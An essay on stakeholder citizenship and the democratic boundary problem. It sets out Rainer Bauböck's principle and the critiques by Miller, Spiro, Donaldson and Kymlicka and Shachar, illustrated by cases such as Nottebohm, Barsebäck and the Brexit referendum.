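# Stakeholder citizenship: a stake in a community's future as the test of democratic membership

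## The question of who belongs to the people

Stakeholder citizenship is a position in political theory about who has a claim to belong to a democratic community. In its fullest statement, *Democratic inclusion*, the political theorist Rainer Bauböck (2018) argues that people have a claim to citizenship in a community if their autonomy and well-being depend on that community governing itself and flourishing. He offers this as an answer to the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the people that is to decide democratically. Legislators and courts regularly face this question when they decide whether a foreigner who has lived in a country for twenty years may vote there, whether an emigrant keeps the vote after leaving, and who may vote when a region such as Scotland holds a referendum on independence.

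### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

A vote cannot by itself settle who belongs to the people, because someone must first decide who may vote. Suppose a country cannot agree whether foreign residents should take part in its elections, and its government calls a referendum. Officials must then draw up a list of voters. If they include foreign residents, they have already treated them as part of the people, and if they omit them, they have already shut them out. A further referendum on who may vote in the first one would need its own list, and so on without end. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius sets out this regress in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*.

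The choice of who may vote can also settle the result. In 1998 voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in referendums, while the citizens of Great Britain took part only through their government. Arrhenius remarks that an old-style Unionist would have preferred a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have dismissed either as gerrymandering, because nationalists considered the border itself illegitimate. Both could be sincere democrats and still disagree about which majority matters, a disagreement that counting more votes would not resolve.

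Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer who advised the governments of Ceylon and Pakistan, remarked that the people cannot decide until somebody has decided who the people are, a point later writers often repeat. Jennings (1956) was writing at the end of the colonial empires, in a book that began as a series of BBC talks, about what constitution to give a country that was about to govern itself for the first time. For him the problem was practical. A demand that "the people" of a colony determine their own future presupposes some definition of who belongs to that people, and the vote cannot supply it. According to Bauböck, hardly anyone before the 1970s noticed this circularity except critics of national self-determination like Jennings. Aristotle had discussed who counts as a citizen of a city, but modern theorists of democracy mostly took the people as given.

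In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the question of who legitimately makes up the people was "almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers" who write about democracy. He later criticized the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who defined democracy as a competition among leaders for the people's vote and let every people define itself. Dahl replied that any group would then count as a democracy so long as it voted fairly among its own members, even if it ruled over a vast majority whom it excluded. A party elite that held honest elections within its own ranks would qualify. A theory of democracy therefore needs some account of when exclusion is wrong, which Schumpeter's theory lacked.

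In 1983 Frederick Whelan, also an American political scientist, gave the boundary problem its name. He argued that democracy, as a method by which a group makes decisions, presupposes the group and therefore cannot settle disputes over what the group is. Näsström, in *The Legitimacy of the People*, quotes his conclusion that the problem is "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory". Whelan hoped that admitting this would temper the claim that democracy is the sole foundation of legitimate government. Dahl, too, came to think that democratic ideas yield no definite answer. Näsström also cites Rogers Smith's view that human rights cannot solve the problem either, because they belong to everyone and so do not define a particular people.

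Arrhenius thinks both of them gave up too early. He separates democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal, for example an ideal of how to share power fairly. Nobody should expect a method of counting votes to pick its own voters, but anyone who spells out an ideal of fair shares in power has to say who is due a share. That answer comes from argument, and one can check an actual list of voters against it. This seems right as far as it goes, since the regress rules out a purely procedural solution but leaves open whether a good principle exists.

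Bauböck also complains that much of the literature takes one of two shortcuts. Some theorists accept existing states and let each one decide who its citizens are, perhaps with minor criticisms. Others use a democratic principle to challenge every existing border. The philosopher Robert Goodin, for example, concludes that only an electorate of all humankind would be legitimate. Neither approach is much help to a parliament that has to write a citizenship law.

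### Polity, citizenry and demos

The argument distinguishes four things that people confuse in everyday speech. A *polity* is a political community that governs itself, such as a state, a city or a union of states. Its *citizenry* consists of all its members, including infants and others who do not vote. The *demos* is the part of the citizenry that has the right to vote, and the *franchise* is that right. The distinction between citizenry and demos is Bauböck's. Other writers often use "demos" for either, which makes it easy to confuse claims about membership with claims about voting rights.

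The word "citizenship" is also used loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Citizenship* (2006) defines a citizen as someone who belongs to a political community and has the rights and duties that go with it. It separates three elements: a legal status, active participation in political institutions, and an identity that people draw from belonging. *Citizenship status* means the legal status. A newborn child has it before taking part in anything, and a foreign resident may lack it despite marching in demonstrations, following the local news and feeling thoroughly at home.

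A person also does not need citizenship to be protected by the law. Bauböck points to the Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which defines who is a citizen in its opening sentence, but whose due process and equal protection clauses apply to "any person". A Canadian on trial in Texas has a right to a fair hearing there, but that does not give her a right to vote for the governor.

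A person can live under a state's laws without belonging to its citizenry or its demos. Valentini (2024) describes her own case in *Who Should Decide?*. She is an Italian citizen who had lived in the United Kingdom for years, with short interruptions, when the country held its 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. She was subject to British law like her neighbours but, because she was not a British citizen, she had no place in the demos that voted. She was still a citizen of Italy, where she did not live, and therefore of the European Union, which the British were voting on whether to leave. British toddlers, by contrast, were full members of the citizenry but had no vote either.

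Valentini could probably have changed her situation by becoming a British citizen, which would have made her a member of both the citizenry and the demos. She notes that long-term residents would typically have qualified, although the process had hurdles. Many people in her position never applied because they assumed that Britain's membership of the European Union would continue to guarantee their rights. Her residence in Britain ended in December 2020. By the time she wrote about it, she lived in Germany, again as a resident of one state and a citizen of another.

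Some European and Latin American states let foreign residents vote in local elections. A person can therefore belong to the demos of a city without belonging to the demos of the state.

### The affected and the subjected

Two principles dominate the debate over who ought to be included. The *all-affected principle* holds that people whose interests a decision affects have a claim to be included in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, connects it with a Latin maxim, roughly that what touches all should have the approval of all, and with the intuition that I should want a say in decisions that significantly affect my life. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of Barsebäck, a nuclear power plant that Sweden built on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of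 site. All of Copenhagen lay within forty kilometres of the plant, and the Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, yet they had hardly any democratic influence over the decision. The all-affected principle would include them. But it also includes different people for each decision, and Dahl and Whelan both worried that it would require a new electorate every time. Arrhenius concedes that nobody could run elections like that, but answers that the principle can still serve as an ideal for judging the elections we do run.

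The *all-subjected principle* usually includes fewer people, because it gives a claim to inclusion to those whom a government coerces or binds by law. In Sweden, it leaves out the people of Copenhagen, since Swedish law does not govern their daily lives, but includes a foreign worker who has settled there, because the authorities can tax, fine and imprison her. Many people find this closer to the old phrase "government by the governed". However, Arrhenius asks whether someone who spends a fortnight in South Africa every year, and must obey its law while she is there, gets some share in its elections. On a literal reading, the law binds even people who never go, since anyone who went and broke it would be liable to prosecution, and the principle would then include the whole world. Its defenders have to say how much subjection is enough, and whether they mean legal duties, the force that backs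 them, or both.

Valentini tests both principles against her own experience and finds that neither fits. She thinks the American presidential election of 2016 affected her interests more than the British referendum did. She could vote in neither, but only her exclusion from the referendum struck her as unfair. She does not find subjection a satisfactory explanation either, since American law also addresses commands and threats to people outside the country. She attributes the grievance partly to feasibility, because Britain could easily have let long-term residents from the European Union vote, whereas the United States could not have enfranchised the world. She also felt that Britain was unilaterally changing the terms on which she had moved there. She concludes more broadly that no single principle can determine who should decide in every setting. One person's sense of grievance is weak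 evidence for that, and she treats her intuitions as provisional. But her case is a problem for the view that the size of a person's interests alone determines membership.

### How people become citizens in law

States do not consult either principle when they confer citizenship status. They rely on rules about birth and on applications.

Under the birthplace rule, or *ius soli* (right of the soil), a child acquires the citizenship of the country where it is born. The best-known version, in the Fourteenth Amendment, covers everyone born in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction. Other countries attach conditions, commonly about how long the parents have lived there. Germany introduced a conditional birthplace rule in 2000. Greece passed one in 2010, its highest administrative court struck the law down in 2013, and parliament passed a modified version in 2015. Ireland, by contrast,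 had an unconditional rule, which its voters ended in a constitutional referendum in 2004. The referendum is a practical example of the boundary problem, since existing members of the demos voted on who would be citizens after them.

The descent rule, *ius sanguinis* (right of blood), gives a child the citizenship of a parent, often regardless of where the child is born. Bauböck observed in 2018 that many European states let citizenship pass through any number of generations born abroad. Most states combine descent and birthplace, and the results can be uneven. A child born in the United States to parents from a country with a descent rule may have two citizenships from birth, while a child born to foreigners in a country that grants citizenship only by descent may grow up with the same schoolfriends and first language as everyone else there and still be a foreigner at eighteen.

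*Birthright citizenship* is citizenship by birthplace or descent. It comes automatically, without the infant's consent, and people normally hold it for life. *Naturalisation* means acquiring citizenship after birth, normally on application. Applicants have to meet the state's conditions, which in much of Europe have included tests of language and civic knowledge since the late 1990s. Since the end of the nineteenth century, states have generally refrained from naturalising first-generation immigrants against their will.

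These rules determine who is a citizen, but not whether those are the right people. Bauböck calls such rules legal mechanisms, not normative principles. Anyone who criticises or defends the Irish referendum needs a reason why birth in a country's territory should count.

One question is whether a stake in a community's future is a better test of membership than being affected by its decisions, being subject to its laws, or having been born in the right place or to the right parents. Another comes from work on artificial intelligence. Some writers have proposed that an advanced AI should act on people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better. As Jennings might have pointed out, somebody would first have to choose the people, and the question is whether the test that selects a state's citizens could select them too.

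## What the stakeholder principle says

Bauböck (2007), in *Stakeholder Citizenship and Transnational Political Participation*, proposed an early version of the stakeholder principle to replace his own earlier view. In 1994 he had argued that people have a claim to citizenship in a state if they depend on its government to guarantee their basic rights. He came to think this included too many people. American foreign policy had deeply affected Iraqis' fundamental rights, for example, but he did not believe this gave them a right to vote in American elections.

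The article examined whether emigrants should be able to vote in their home countries, which close to a hundred countries and territories allowed by law. The all-subjected principle excludes most emigrants because they live under another country's laws, while the all-affected principle includes them along with a great many foreigners. Bauböck looked instead for an interest in citizenship itself. He proposed that people are stakeholders in a polity if the circumstances of their lives link their future well-being to its flourishing. In this version, stakeholders have a claim to take part in the decisions that shape the polity's common future.

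A year later, Bauböck (2008) addressed governments directly in *Stakeholder Citizenship*, a paper for a transatlantic council on migration policy. He argued that everyone with a stake in the future of a politically organised society has a moral claim to be its citizen, and that nobody else has. The exclusion was new to his formula, and it made the principle a ground for refusing people as well as admitting them. He also wrote that a person's stake comes from facts of their biography, such as growing up in the society, living there for a long time or having close family there, rather than from individual choice.

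*Morphing the Demos into the right shape* (Bauböck 2015) applied the principle to cities as well as states. It also revised the formula, so that people have a claim to membership if and only if their autonomy and well-being are linked to the self-government and flourishing of a particular polity. The 2007 formula mentioned only well-being and flourishing, although the article containing it argued that self-government is what makes membership in a democracy valuable in itself. Read alone, the earlier formula would give no reason to object to a colony whose rulers administered it generously.

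In the 2018 book, Bauböck replaces the link with dependence, so people's autonomy and well-being must depend on the polity's self-government and flourishing. He also drops the word "only" from the formula, although he still holds that a polity may turn away people without a stake. David Miller, an Oxford political theorist who responds to him in the same book, finds the 2015 wording more helpful.

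By Bauböck's own account, his first versions of the principle opposed theories that were written only from the viewpoint of the country migrants had moved to. His versions accounted for a migrant's stake in two countries at once, but they fit poorly with local elections in some European countries, where all foreign residents can vote and people who have moved away cannot. He approved of this practice, though it looked more like the all-subjected principle than like his own. He did not think different moral principles could apply to states and cities, so he rewrote the stakeholder principle as a match between the individual's claim to inclusion and the polity's claim to govern itself. Because a city and a state need different things to govern themselves, the same principle can support different membership rules for each.

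### The parts of the definition

The definition refers to the individual's autonomy (roughly, a person's control over her own life) and well-being (how well that life goes), and to the polity's self-government and flourishing. Bauböck uses "self-government" to mean that citizens take part, or have representatives, in democratic institutions that follow their collective will and their common good, so good administration by somebody else would not be enough.

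Flourishing is the vaguest of the four terms. Bauböck thinks that a polity flourishes better when its citizens feel attached to it, and that people with strong ties to a failing polity lead worse lives because of it, but neither claim provides a way to measure flourishing. He concedes that his statement of the principle is "necessarily quite general", since it has to cover every kind of polity. As a result, the principle alone will seldom decide a hard case.

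The dependence is open-ended. Suppose a woman from Portugal has lived in Lyon for fifteen years. How well her life goes will depend on whether French courts stay independent, how the schools treat her children, what happens to her pension, and on matters that nobody has yet put on a political agenda. Her neighbours are in the same position because they rely on the same institutions for protection and public services. Bauböck describes such people as having a personal fate that depends on a polity's long-term prospects.

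A stakeholder need not care about politics. Some republican theorists hold that political participation is valuable in itself. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka has objected that citizens of modern liberal states cannot live up to this ideal, and that a state could use it to exclude people it considers lacking in civic virtue. Bauböck accepts the objection and claims only that everybody, including people who never vote, has an interest in belonging to a self-governing polity.

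Stakeholders have a claim to citizenship but may decline it. In Bauböck's view, an immigrant who holds another citizenship must be free not to naturalise, and an emigrant must be free to give up her old citizenship once she has a new one. Since 2018 the claim has also been to a place in the citizenry, and a further argument is needed to establish a right to vote. The 2007 version, which gave stakeholders a claim to participate in collective decisions, would have been hard to apply to infants.

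### A stake in membership

People commonly use "stakeholder" for anyone affected by a decision, such as a company's suppliers or the neighbours of a building site. Bauböck complains that readers have taken his principle in this sense, so he prefers the phrase "citizenship stakeholders", meaning people who have a stake in being members.

For a nuclear power plant beside an international border, such as Barsebäck, Bauböck suggests holding a referendum in both countries and requiring a majority in each. Separate majorities give the neighbours a veto, whereas the larger country could outvote the smaller one if all the votes were added together. The neighbours would have power over the plant without becoming citizens of the country that wants to build it or gaining a vote on its schools or taxes.

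Helping a country does not create a stake in it either. Many emigrants send money home or invest there, and governments that have benefited from this have been readier to offer them the vote. Bauböck objects that such contributions are voluntary and depend on people's wealth and effort. Votes given in return would have to be unequal, since some emigrants contribute a great deal and others nothing. He writes that an outsider who supports a country's economy, culture or politics has no general claim to its citizenship unless she is prepared to tie her own fate to it by moving there. Revolutionary France made the English-born pamphleteer Thomas Paine an honorary citizen, and he sat in its National Convention, but this was an exception for an individual of special merit.

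### Miller's two readings

Miller asks what connects an individual's autonomy and well-being with the self-government of a polity. One possible answer is the utilitarian one that a self-governing polity of the right size and shape protects people's interests better than any other arrangement. Ireland under British rule and Algeria under French rule seem to fit this answer, since institutions closer to the people would probably have governed both better. But Miller doubts that Slovaks enjoy more autonomy and well-being than they did before Czechoslovakia broke up. If they do not, the utilitarian answer implies there was no sound case for dividing the country. Miller thinks it can be legitimate to redraw a border around a distinct people without showing that the new states will protect anyone's interests better.

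The connection might instead be psychological. People may feel free only if they identify with their government and see their own freedom as part of their people's freedom. Miller thinks this feeling drives many independence movements, but it makes a strange rule for choosing citizens. A state would have to exclude indifferent residents and admit foreigners living abroad who identified with it.

Bauböck agrees that both readings fail. He restates the utilitarian one as the view that individuals belong wherever a state would best protect their interests. He suspects that this view would give so many people a claim to Swedish citizenship that Sweden could no longer govern itself. Someone whose strongest ties are to a badly run country does lead a worse life because of it, but he thinks her country needs to do better, and she gains no claim against Sweden merely because Sweden is better run.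 If she moves to Sweden, her life will after some time also depend on Swedish institutions, and she will then have a claim, whether she moved for a higher salary or for some other reason.

This is a good answer to a slightly different objection. Bauböck acknowledges that he rephrased Miller's readings to set disputed borders aside. Miller's Slovaks were not choosing among existing states, and the Swedish example does not show whether they should have had a state of their own.

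Bauböck accepts that citizens ought to share a sense of belonging, but he expects it to develop as they govern themselves together, and he does not think a state should use it to select members. In 2007 he also wrote that emotional attachment and nationalist sentiment do not qualify anyone to vote. He listed objective circumstances that do indicate an interest in membership: birth in the territory, present or past residence, a citizen parent, or marriage to a citizen. International lawyers call such a tie a *genuine link*. In his view, claims to citizenship depend on these ties, whatever the person feels or stands to gain.

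### The monk, the passport collector and the admirer of France

Three examples from the exchange show what this commits Bauböck to. One is a secluded monastic order whose members take little interest in what happens outside their walls and want the state to leave them alone. Bauböck thinks they are still better off as citizens of a democracy than as stateless persons or subjects of an autocrat. Miller has some doubt about this, and points out that even if it is true, democracy is useful to the monks only as a means. They see no connection between their own flourishing and the self-government of the country around them. On the psychological reading, they would have no stake, and the state could take away their votes.

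Miller also describes members of a cosmopolitan elite who are so rich that changing countries would be only a mild inconvenience. They have no emotional stake in any country and do not mind if one collapses, as long as they can get their money out first. Bauböck, in his reply, turns them into a single wealthy man who collects passports.

Bauböck calls both the monk and the collector free riders, because they enjoy the benefits of collective self-government and contribute nothing to it, but he does not think this disqualifies them from citizenship. A monk who was born to citizens, or who has lived in the country for decades, has the same tie to it as the shopkeeper outside the monastery. Citizenship in a stable democracy is important for his autonomy and well-being even if he does not value it. The same is true of the collector, but only in countries where he meets the ordinary criteria of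 birth or residence, so Bauböck's reply does not justify every citizenship the collector holds.

The third character is a passionate Francophile who lives outside France. She follows French news, celebrates when the French football team wins, and was deeply disturbed by the massacre at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. She probably feels more for France than many French citizens do. Miller thinks this should not qualify her for citizenship, and Bauböck agrees, because her preferences are irrelevant to the boundary of the French citizenry.

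Her case is harder than either of them suggests. Miller stipulates that she cannot move to France for legal or practical reasons. If French immigration law stops her, the French state is preventing her from acquiring the tie that would give her a claim. The stakeholder principle does not help her, since it distributes citizenship according to the ties people already have. Bauböck treats admission as a separate matter and argues that liberal states have a general duty to justify their immigration controls.

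The word "depend" is an awkward fit for the collector, since a billionaire with four passports does not obviously depend on any one of the four countries. He needs membership in some stable democracy, and his birth or residence determines which. So dependence seems to explain why everyone needs a citizenship, while objective ties seem to determine where each person should have it. The older wording, which refers more loosely to a link, arguably describes this better than the 2018 formula.

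### Refusal, and the place of other polities

The Francophile is one of the people a polity may refuse. Bauböck calls the relation between individual and collective self-government bidirectional. Individuals can claim inclusion if their autonomy depends on the polity's freedom, and the polity can reject people without a stake on the ground that including them would undermine its citizens' capacity to govern themselves. His main example is citizenship that passes by descent through any number of generations born abroad. Where this citizenship includes the right to vote, people with no stake in the country vote alongside people who have one.

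Under the stakeholder principle, a majority of existing citizens has no authority to keep out someone who has a stake in the community's future, even if it would prefer to. Bauböck argues against the view that a state may pick its members under its own rules, as a club does. He says that in liberal democracies even social clubs may no longer discriminate by race, gender or ethnic origin, and that states are responsible for much more fundamental interests than clubs are.

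Whether a person has a stake in a polity depends partly on the other polities to which she belongs or might belong. In 2007 Bauböck described migrants as standing in a triangular relation to two or more states. In his 2018 book he made this relation part of the principle itself, which now relates an individual, a particular polity and other polities. He derives two questions from it for anyone writing a citizenship law. The first is why and how a person's autonomy and well-being depend on this polity, given its place among others. The second is under what conditions the polity can govern itself without encroaching on its neighbours' equally legitimate claims, and which membership rules suit those conditions.

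Bauböck uses himself as an example. He is an Austrian citizen by birth and had been living in Italy for several years. He is also a citizen of the European Union, which derives its citizenship from that of its member states. Living in Italy activated some of his rights as a European citizen but did not change that status. If he moved to another city, living there would be enough to give him a claim to local citizenship. He thinks citizenship of a state, by contrast, should normally begin at birth and last for life. He admits that it might seem absurd to derive three such different rules from one idea. They look less arbitrary once we ask what each kind of polity needs to govern itself alongside the others.

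A city can safely end the membership of people who leave, because they remain citizens of a state. If states did the same, some people would have no citizenship at all. Bauböck imagines a child born in one country to parents who are citizens of a second. If both countries made her citizenship conditional on later residence, and the family settled in a third country before she met either condition, she could be stateless until she qualified for naturalisation there. A legislator who considered each country separately, and asked only whether the child had lived there long enough, would not notice the problem.

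On the question about borders that the Swedish example left open, Bauböck accepts a claim to self-government only if other polities with legitimate claims can govern themselves at the same time, a condition he calls compossibility. A national minority with secure territorial autonomy inside a democratic state must therefore respect the state's borders, and the state must in turn guarantee that autonomy. He allows secession as a remedy where a state has persistently violated a group's right to govern itself, as France did in Algeria. Those who demand self-government must also speak for everyone with a stake in the territory, not just for its dominant nationality.

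Neither condition concerns whether people will be richer or better governed afterwards, so the case for a Slovak state would not depend on whether Slovaks have gained from it. But the conditions do not clearly support that state either, because if Slovaks already had enough autonomy within Czechoslovakia, the stakeholder principle gave them no right to leave without Czech agreement. Miller, who wants to give nationality more weight, would probably not be satisfied.

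### Infants, people with cognitive disabilities and animals

Bauböck himself points out that the emphasis on self-government creates a difficulty about people who cannot take part in it. Citizens need not participate, but they must have the opportunity, which is worth little to someone who lacks the capacity to use it. A newborn baby or an adult with a severe cognitive disability might therefore seem to have no stake. The rival principles avoid this difficulty, because decisions can affect a baby's interests and the law governs her life from birth.

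Bauböck argues that a polity is a human society that spans generations, so it must include the very young and the dying, whatever they can do or contribute. People become members at birth, and self-government belongs to the whole society, including members who cannot vote. He rejects the simpler explanation that babies are citizens because they will one day be voters. If that were the reason, a state could treat them as residents with a right to protection until the age of majority, and only then make them citizens.

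Children are thus full citizens although they are outside the demos. Bauböck does not find this degrading, because treating children as children includes letting them take part in decisions that concern them. But he would say that a wise and kind monarch who made every decision for adults would degrade them by treating them as minors, however good the decisions were.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who wrote a book on the political rights of animals, attack this position in their response. They begin with *metics*, the resident foreigners of ancient Athens, who could live in the city permanently without becoming citizens. Most democratic theorists now agree that it is wrong to keep immigrant workers and their children in that position. Donaldson and Kymlicka think it is wrong because these immigrants have become members of society, and citizenship should follow social membership. But children,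 people with cognitive disabilities and domesticated animals are members of society too. They conclude that Bauböck's position saves immigrants from being metics but makes metics of this larger group.

Donaldson and Kymlicka object to what the political theorist Stacy Clifford calls the *capacity contract*, the assumption that some members of society are by nature fit to rule and the others to be ruled. They trace it to Aristotle, who held that only beings capable of speech can belong to a political community. They think Bauböck calls children citizens but withholds the substance of citizenship. When he says that the whole society governs itself, they ask how anyone outside the demos takes part. Chess club members who make their own rules are governing themselves, but adults who make laws for children, disabled people and animals are ruling over others, which a right to self-government cannot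 justify.

Donaldson and Kymlicka propose that we first settle who belongs to the community and then look for ways to give each member a say. This reverses the usual order, which is to list what citizens do, such as voting or sitting on juries, and then ask who is capable of it. A young child or a person with a severe disability may not argue in sentences, but both have preferences and express them through sounds, gestures and behaviour. People who know them well can offer them alternatives, watch how they respond, and use what they learn to inform public decisions. Donaldson and Kymlicka see no reason to limit this to human beings. Dogs and cattle also trust, cooperate and communicate, and after centuries of being bred to depend on humans, they have no other home.

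Donaldson and Kymlicka want to enfranchise only some animals, and they use Bauböck's own principles to decide which. Animals in remote wilderness have interests that pollution and flight paths affect, and people should take those interests into account. Pigeons and foxes in cities, which the authorities lawfully poison or shoot, ought to have some legal protection. In their view, only domesticated animals have a stake in membership.

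Bauböck concedes that a democratic state must support the participation of children and people with disabilities as far as their capacities and wishes allow. He describes voters as trustees for citizens who cannot vote, and he is attracted to a proposal by the political theorist David Owen, another respondent, to give adults a second vote to elect special representatives for children. But he insists that members of the demos need a minimum of linguistic and cognitive capacity. Officeholders need it because even children would not want a child to govern them. Voters need it because an elite would rule unaccountably if voters could not understand what candidates stand for and remove officeholders who abuse their power.

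His position on disability is not entirely consistent. In one passage he places people with severe cognitive disabilities outside the full demos and accepts that others will govern them paternalistically. In another he writes that people with cognitive impairments should keep the vote by default, with specially appointed ombudspersons also representing them. Perhaps he means that the default does not apply in the most severe cases, but he does not say who would decide which cases qualify.

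Bauböck concedes little to the case for making animals citizens. He argues that the other two principles already cover them, since laws can protect domesticated animals and legislators can consider their needs. He does not see what the animals would gain from being called citizens. He also argues that humans have always lived in separate political communities, which define their membership in relation to one another and continue from one generation to the next, and he does not think this kind of membership can extend across species. Finally, he doubts that animals have anything like the human interest in having their political membership recognized or in living under a democratic constitution.

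The appeal to generations cannot establish this conclusion alone, since cattle and dogs are also born into human societies generation after generation. The doubt about an animal's interest in democracy is not enough either, because a newborn baby does not care about the constitution. Bauböck also needs to claim that membership in a polity is part of the human condition but not the animal one. Donaldson and Kymlicka can fairly object that this excludes animals because of their species before considering dependence.

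Bauböck's argument is stronger when it turns to relations with other polities. A baby with a severe disability who has no citizenship may have no country obliged to admit her, however well her parents look after her. A dog does not face that problem, and a decent law against cruelty can protect it without making it a member. But that protection depends on people passing the law. Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that states regulate where domesticated animals live, what they eat, whether they reproduce, and when and how people kill them. The voters who approve such rules will never live under them, and many benefit from their harshness. Bauböck defends elections on the ground that nobody should have to trust rulers as a small child trusts its parents, yet he leaves animals to rely on that kind of trust.

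## Birth, descent, residence and purchase as evidence of a stake

Officials cannot observe how far a person's autonomy and well-being depend on a country, so legislators base citizenship laws on facts that officials can check from a birth certificate, a parent's passport, a registered address or a bank transfer. A rule based on any one of these facts misclassifies some people. Under a birthplace rule, for example, a child who leaves the country a week after birth and never returns qualifies for citizenship, while her cousin who arrived at the age of two and remembers no other country does not.

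### The Nottebohm case

The doctrine of the genuine link goes back to a dispute about Friedrich Nottebohm, a German businessman who settled in Guatemala in 1905 and made his career there. In October 1939, a few weeks after the Second World War began, he applied for citizenship of Liechtenstein, where one of his brothers lived. Liechtenstein waived its requirement of three years' residence and charged him 37,500 Swiss francs plus an annual tax. He became a citizen within weeks, lost his German nationality as a result, and returned to Guatemala early in 1940. Guatemala later joined the war against Germany and treated him as an enemy despite his new citizenship. Its police arrested him in 1943, the United States interned him until 1946, and Guatemala confiscated his property. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on his behalf.

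In 1955 the International Court of Justice ruled, by eleven votes to three, that Liechtenstein could not bring a claim against Guatemala on Nottebohm's behalf. The judges held that Guatemala did not have to recognise his new nationality in that claim, since he had hardly any ties to Liechtenstein and had lived in Guatemala for more than thirty years. They did not decide whether he was a citizen under Liechtenstein's own law. They described nationality as a legal bond based on "a social fact of attachment, a genuine connection of existence, interests, and sentiments".

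Bauböck quoted this sentence in 2008 and wrote that the judgment had already spelled out stakeholder citizenship. That is a generous reading. The judges were deciding when one state may sue another. Their reasoning gave Nottebohm no right to become a Guatemalan, although he had made his life in Guatemala, and it left him with no state that could take up his case. The court also counted sentiments, which Bauböck thinks should not qualify anyone for citizenship.

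In his 2018 book, Bauböck notes that governments invoke the legal doctrine of the genuine link against each other to defend or dispute a grant of nationality. He proposes it as a critical standard that anyone can use to judge whether a citizenship law picks out the people who have strong ties to the polity. The standard has no fixed measure, such as a number of years or relatives, because the relevant ties depend on the kind of polity. A woman who was born and raised in Florence and moved to Milan has no claim to remain a citizen of Florence. If she moves to Canada, having been born and raised in Italy may be enough for her to remain an Italian and have a right to return.

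Bauböck opposes using the standard to take citizenship away, so in practice it mainly governs who acquires it. Several states withdraw citizenship from people who have lived abroad for a long time or acquired another nationality, on the ground that they have lost their genuine link. Bauböck admits that his opposition may look paradoxical, but argues that people normally hold a state's citizenship for life, so living elsewhere does not show that the link has gone unless the person wants to give up their citizenship. In 2015 he and Vesco Paskalev argued that only fraud in acquiring citizenship was clearly a legitimate ground for withdrawing it, and even then with a time limit and a safeguard against statelessness.

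Peter Spiro, an American law professor who responds to Bauböck in the same book, doubts that it can do even this. He points out that a genuine link is easy to establish, since international law accepts birth in the territory whatever happens afterwards and would almost certainly accept ancestry too. Ties also vary in strength, while a person either is or isn't a citizen. Spiro thinks this mattered less when few people migrated and most had one country. Now many have a strong tie to one state, a moderate tie to another and a negligible one to a third, and a threshold will fall somewhere between the strongest and the weakest.

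### Why states rely on birth

Every independent state gives citizenship automatically to children born in its territory to resident citizens. Bauböck thinks this practice is part of being a state. He argues that if a state automatically made citizens of all its residents and took citizenship from everyone who left, it would no longer be recognisable as an independent state. He still thinks that giving citizenship at birth needs an ethical defence.

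He first defends birthright citizenship as a protection against statelessness. Officials can easily establish where a child was born or who her parents are, so few children end up stateless if citizenship follows automatically. Birthright citizenship also makes it harder for governments to get rid of people. International law requires states to readmit their nationals. If citizenship depended on residence, a government could force its opponents into exile and then cancel their citizenship because they no longer lived in the country.

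Bauböck also expects people who see themselves as members of a community spanning generations to take a longer view of the common good and to consider citizens not yet born. In 2008 he had put this more strongly, writing that a lasting democracy needs a stable core of people who grew up as its citizens and expect their children to live there.

His most persuasive argument seems to be that rulers who could choose the citizens could exclude their adversaries and reward their supporters with membership. Democratic majorities could likewise exclude an unpopular minority. When citizenship comes with birth, nobody has to decide whether a child of that minority belongs, so there is less to fight about. Children benefit in particular, because they share their parents' citizenship and keep it if the parents die or divorce.

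Spiro replies that these advantages have little to do with a stake. Birthright citizenship reduces statelessness, but he cannot see how that connects the rule to stakeholder theory, and remarks that there is "a whiff of reverse-engineering here". He suspects that states pass citizenship on at birth mainly because examining everyone individually would be expensive. The method used to work well because most children of citizens spent their lives among other citizens. He also does not see why a stake should require a community that continues through the generations, since people care deeply about universities, clubs and congregations that their children may never join.

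He is right that the reasons do not derive from any particular child's tie to a particular country. A baby needs some citizenship to be secure, but that need does not determine which one. Bauböck can answer that his principle has two sides, and that a polity needs a stable membership to govern itself. That justifies having a birthright system, but not every result it produces. Bauböck acknowledges this, writing that birthright rules can be severely exclusionary or over-inclusive and that the stakeholder principle should be the standard for correcting them.

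A more general complaint about birthright citizenship is that nobody deserves to be born in Switzerland rather than Chad. The political theorist Joseph Carens compares citizenship to feudal status because people inherit a rank that largely determines their prospects, and immigration controls keep those with a low rank from moving. Bauböck answers that membership in a community of equals should not depend on what people deserve. He agrees that the inequality between countries is troubling, but he thinks it would remain however states allocated citizenship, and that it calls for redistribution or redress where other states have caused it. This seems correct about allocation alone, but Carens objects to birthright combined with border control, and Bauböck's answer is less comforting to the people this combination keeps out.

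### Shachar's alternative

In *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar takes the comparison with inheritance further, arguing that citizenship in a rich country works much like a valuable estate that passes from parents to children and that the law keeps in the family. She proposes a levy on this inherited privilege to benefit children born in poorer countries. She also proposes another basis for membership, *jus nexi* (from a Latin word for a bond or connection), under which a person's actual connection to a society would give her a claim to its citizenship.

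Shachar would keep citizenship at birth but use connection to correct it, so that people who have put down roots in a country gain a claim to belong, and citizenship does not pass forever to descendants who have no tie to it. Bauböck reaches similar results. They differ mostly in how much weight they give to birth. Bauböck treats it as a presumption that a legislature should adjust with clear conditions, such as the parents' years of residence, while Shachar's jus nexi refers directly to the life a person has built.

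This more naturally explains why an adult belongs after living somewhere for twenty years without papers. It helps less with a newborn, whose connections consist almost entirely of her parents' connections and a forecast of where they will raise her. It may also return to officials some of the discretion that Bauböck's argument about politicians was meant to remove. Someone has to decide whether a connection is real enough, and that person may have views about which immigrants are desirable. Legislators could avoid this by setting fixed criteria for connection, but they would then be relying on proxies again.

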